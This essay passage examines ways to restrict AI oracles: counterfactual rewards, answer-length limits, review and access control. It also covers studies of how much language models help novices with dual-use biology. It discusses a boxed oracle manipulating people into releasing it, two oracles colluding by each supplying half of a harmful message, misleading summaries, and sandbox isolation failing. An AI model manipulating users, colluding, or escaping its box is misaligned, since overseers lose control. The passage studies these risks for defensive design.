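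People also check less as they come to trust a system. Gwern's essay compares this with drivers who follow their navigation system without thinking, and cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's point that a summary can leave out a plan's main drawback or present it in the most attractive light. An offline sandbox doesn't prevent that. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom for the stronger conclusion that isolation offers little guarantee of safety if an oracle's aims conflict with those of its users. That conclusion is most convincing for advice that people can't test. An oracle with bad aims would find it much harder to pass off a false solution to an equation, because people can check it.

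In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) looked for designs that would remain safe under the worst assumptions. They imagined an extremely intelligent oracle in a perfect box, with at least one possible answer that would lead people to let it out. The oracle would give that answer if escaping earned it the most reward.

One of their designs removes the incentive. Occasionally and at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic judge later compares it with what actually happened. Only hidden answers earn a reward:

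R = I × S(F, o)

Here I is 1 if the system hid the answer and 0 if people read it, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score that is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F. The oracle gains nothing by giving a manipulative answer, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads the answer.

The drawback is that this "counterfactual oracle" predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. In one experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated companies whose profits depend partly on forecasts. Once a forecast is published, a company that would otherwise have earned 6 earns 70 percent of that plus 60 percent of the predicted profit. If the oracle predicts 6, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, and the prediction is wrong because people believed it. A forecaster rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions could predict 10.5, and the company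 would then earn 10.5. An answer can therefore change the world even when the system has no other way to act and nobody intends to manipulate anyone.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a different way to get answers from a very capable system without giving it goals. To keep it from becoming an agent, they would use a training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, or ask it only counterfactual questions. One planned use is to help researchers build still more capable AI with less danger. The proposal could be combined with an offline sandbox, which removes most of the means for harmful action, while Scientist AI is meant to remove any motive for it.

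Neither protects other people from the user. Bostrom listed misuse as a problem with oracles even when the box works and the oracle is safe. A report of a software flaw is just as correct when the reader plans to exploit the flaw, and that reader will willingly check it.

### Limiting the size of the answer

Restricting the answer channel attacks premise 3. An answer of n bits picks out one of 2^n possibilities, so the length of an answer sets an upper limit on how much it can specify:

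| Permitted answer | Bits | Possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 2 |
| One item from a list of 1,024 | 10 | 1,024 |
| The smallest solution to x² − 61y² = 1 | 59 | About 6 × 10^17 |
| A program of 2,000 characters, at 8 bits each | 16,000 | 2^16,000 |

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can answer only from a short list that people have judged safe. A one-bit answer is very unlikely to persuade anyone to do anything. But the restriction also removes most of a sandbox's usefulness, because the list can contain only answers that somebody thought of beforehand. A model can pick the compound most likely to work as a drug from a list of 1,024 known ones, but it can't propose a new compound or return a program that isn't already on the list.

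Even a short answer can be valuable. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 files contains a flaw, and an expert needs a day to examine each file. Searching in random order would take the expert about 512 days on average. A model that names the right file, which takes only 10 bits, reduces this to a day. The expert still has to find the flaw within the file and write the report, which Mythos Preview did itself.

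A tight limit meant to protect the user from misleading answers can also make answers harder to check, because it may remove the evidence that would expose a misleading one. If a model returns only the claim that the equation in the table has a solution in positive whole numbers, the user has to trust it or search for a solution. With 59 bits, the model can return x and y, and the user can confirm them with one line of code.

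The limit has to cover all the answers combined. A user can reconstruct the 59-bit solution by asking one yes-or-no question about each bit. Together, k answers of n bits each can pick out one of 2^(kn) possibilities. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a case in which people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If they can verify the first half and end that oracle's task before requesting the second half, each answer remains a separate 5-bit message. If they can verify only the combined answer, the two oracles could each supply half of a harmful 10-bit message.

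Few people would accept these limits on an assistant for programming or data analysis, where the useful output is usually a file. The limits make more sense for a narrow decision with known options, such as which of several planned experiments to fund. They don't restrict the computation itself, so a model can still work through ten million cases before it answers yes.

### Work that needs hands and feedback

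In laboratory work, a person has to turn a model's answer into physical results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help with that. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the companies' safety filters. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulate a procedure with both beneficial and dangerous uses.

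Three of the tasks formed the core of the procedure. At face value, language models made no difference to whether people completed all three, since 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) did so with the models and 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) did so with the internet alone.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. With so few successes, they estimate they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results favour the models slightly. People with models did better at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 percent, which narrowly missed statistical significance) and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

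Hong and colleagues saw signs that the effect was small both because the models gave wrong advice and because the work takes hands-on skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tried to separate them. With colleagues from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND, they went through the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task. Before any work at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection, which is purely a matter of comparing sequences. These are the numbers for the group with language models:

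| Stage reached | People |
|---|---|
| Started in the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Chose the right pieces | 33 |
| Also chose the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded at the bench | 12 |

The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly because the right pieces were somewhere among the ones they requested. By that count, only 21 percent of those who chose correctly succeeded at the bench, compared with 41 percent by the new count. Some of the 31 people who chose wrongly would probably have failed at the bench anyway, but many of them had the wrong content before their manual skill was tested, so premise 2 failed before premise 4 did. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

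When the whole task is on a computer, novices gain much more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming problems. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The tasks and participants differ too much from the laboratory trial's for a direct comparison, but the contrast is what we would expect from the four premises, because here the job is done once the novice has the answer. The models on their own often did better than the novices using them, so a person can lose some of the content a model provides as well as put it to use.

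Physical work also requires decisions along the way, because each result affects what to try next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects, cut off at a point where the scientists had to choose their next step. The best two agents, built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria for a good choice. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it. The criteria reflect what the laboratory decided, which may not always have been the best option, and each agent tried each task only once.

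Better decisions would not remove the wait for results. If a project needs ten experiments in sequence and each takes a week, it lasts at least ten weeks, however quickly the model thinks. A network connection wouldn't change this unless the laboratory were automated.

Agents that cannot run a lab experiment can still give researchers a good reason to do one, as Anthropic's September 2026 announcement of a possible new gene-editing mechanism shows. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a large database of DNA sequences for unusual examples of one kind of enzyme. They collected 3,500 examples, which Anthropic narrowed to 20, and one agent noticed a repeating pattern next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Nobody yet knows what the sequences do, and a researcher in Copenhagen claims that his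 unpublished work describes essentially the same finding.

### Which restriction limits what

People often treat disconnecting a model as a general limit on what it can do. It limits some things much more than others:

| Restriction | What it limits | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Direct action, fresh information, new software, feedback from outside | Calculation with what the sandbox holds, and the answer |
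| Less processor time or a smaller token budget | The size of a calculation or search | Results that need little work |
| Fewer packages and files | Methods and facts that depend on them | Whatever the model can write or recall itself |
| A list of permitted answers | What leaves the sandbox | The calculation behind the answer |
| Review before release | Answers that the reviewer recognises as wrong or harmful | Answers that the reviewer misjudges |
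| Restricted access | Who can ask questions and receive answers | Everything that approved users can obtain |

The first row assumes that the isolation works, and in several tests in 2026 it failed.

An operator can partly make up for a missing network by installing software beforehand or uploading recent measurements. But no file can restore models' ability to send messages, which they lost when companies moved their training and testing offline in 2026.

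Limiting the computation itself requires restricting the processor, the token budget or the software. Even then, the effect may be gradual. Suppose each run of a search has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular flaw. A thousand runs have a 63 percent chance of finding it, and halving the budget to 500 runs only lowers that to 39 percent. The smaller budget also hinders a defender as much as an attacker.

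Review and access control restrict the release of a computation's results without changing the computation. Review needs a person or program that can recognise a bad answer, and it slows release. If a reviewer can check ten reports a day, a thousand reports take 100 working days. Access control is quicker, but somebody has to decide whom to trust. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* points out that any real oracle has limited resources, so its operators have to choose which users it serves anyway.

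Mythos Preview found software flaws while running in a container that was already offline, so cutting off its network access would not have made its reports less useful to an attacker. Anthropic instead relied mainly on access control, releasing the model first to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers. This gave them time to repair important software before models with similar abilities became widely available.
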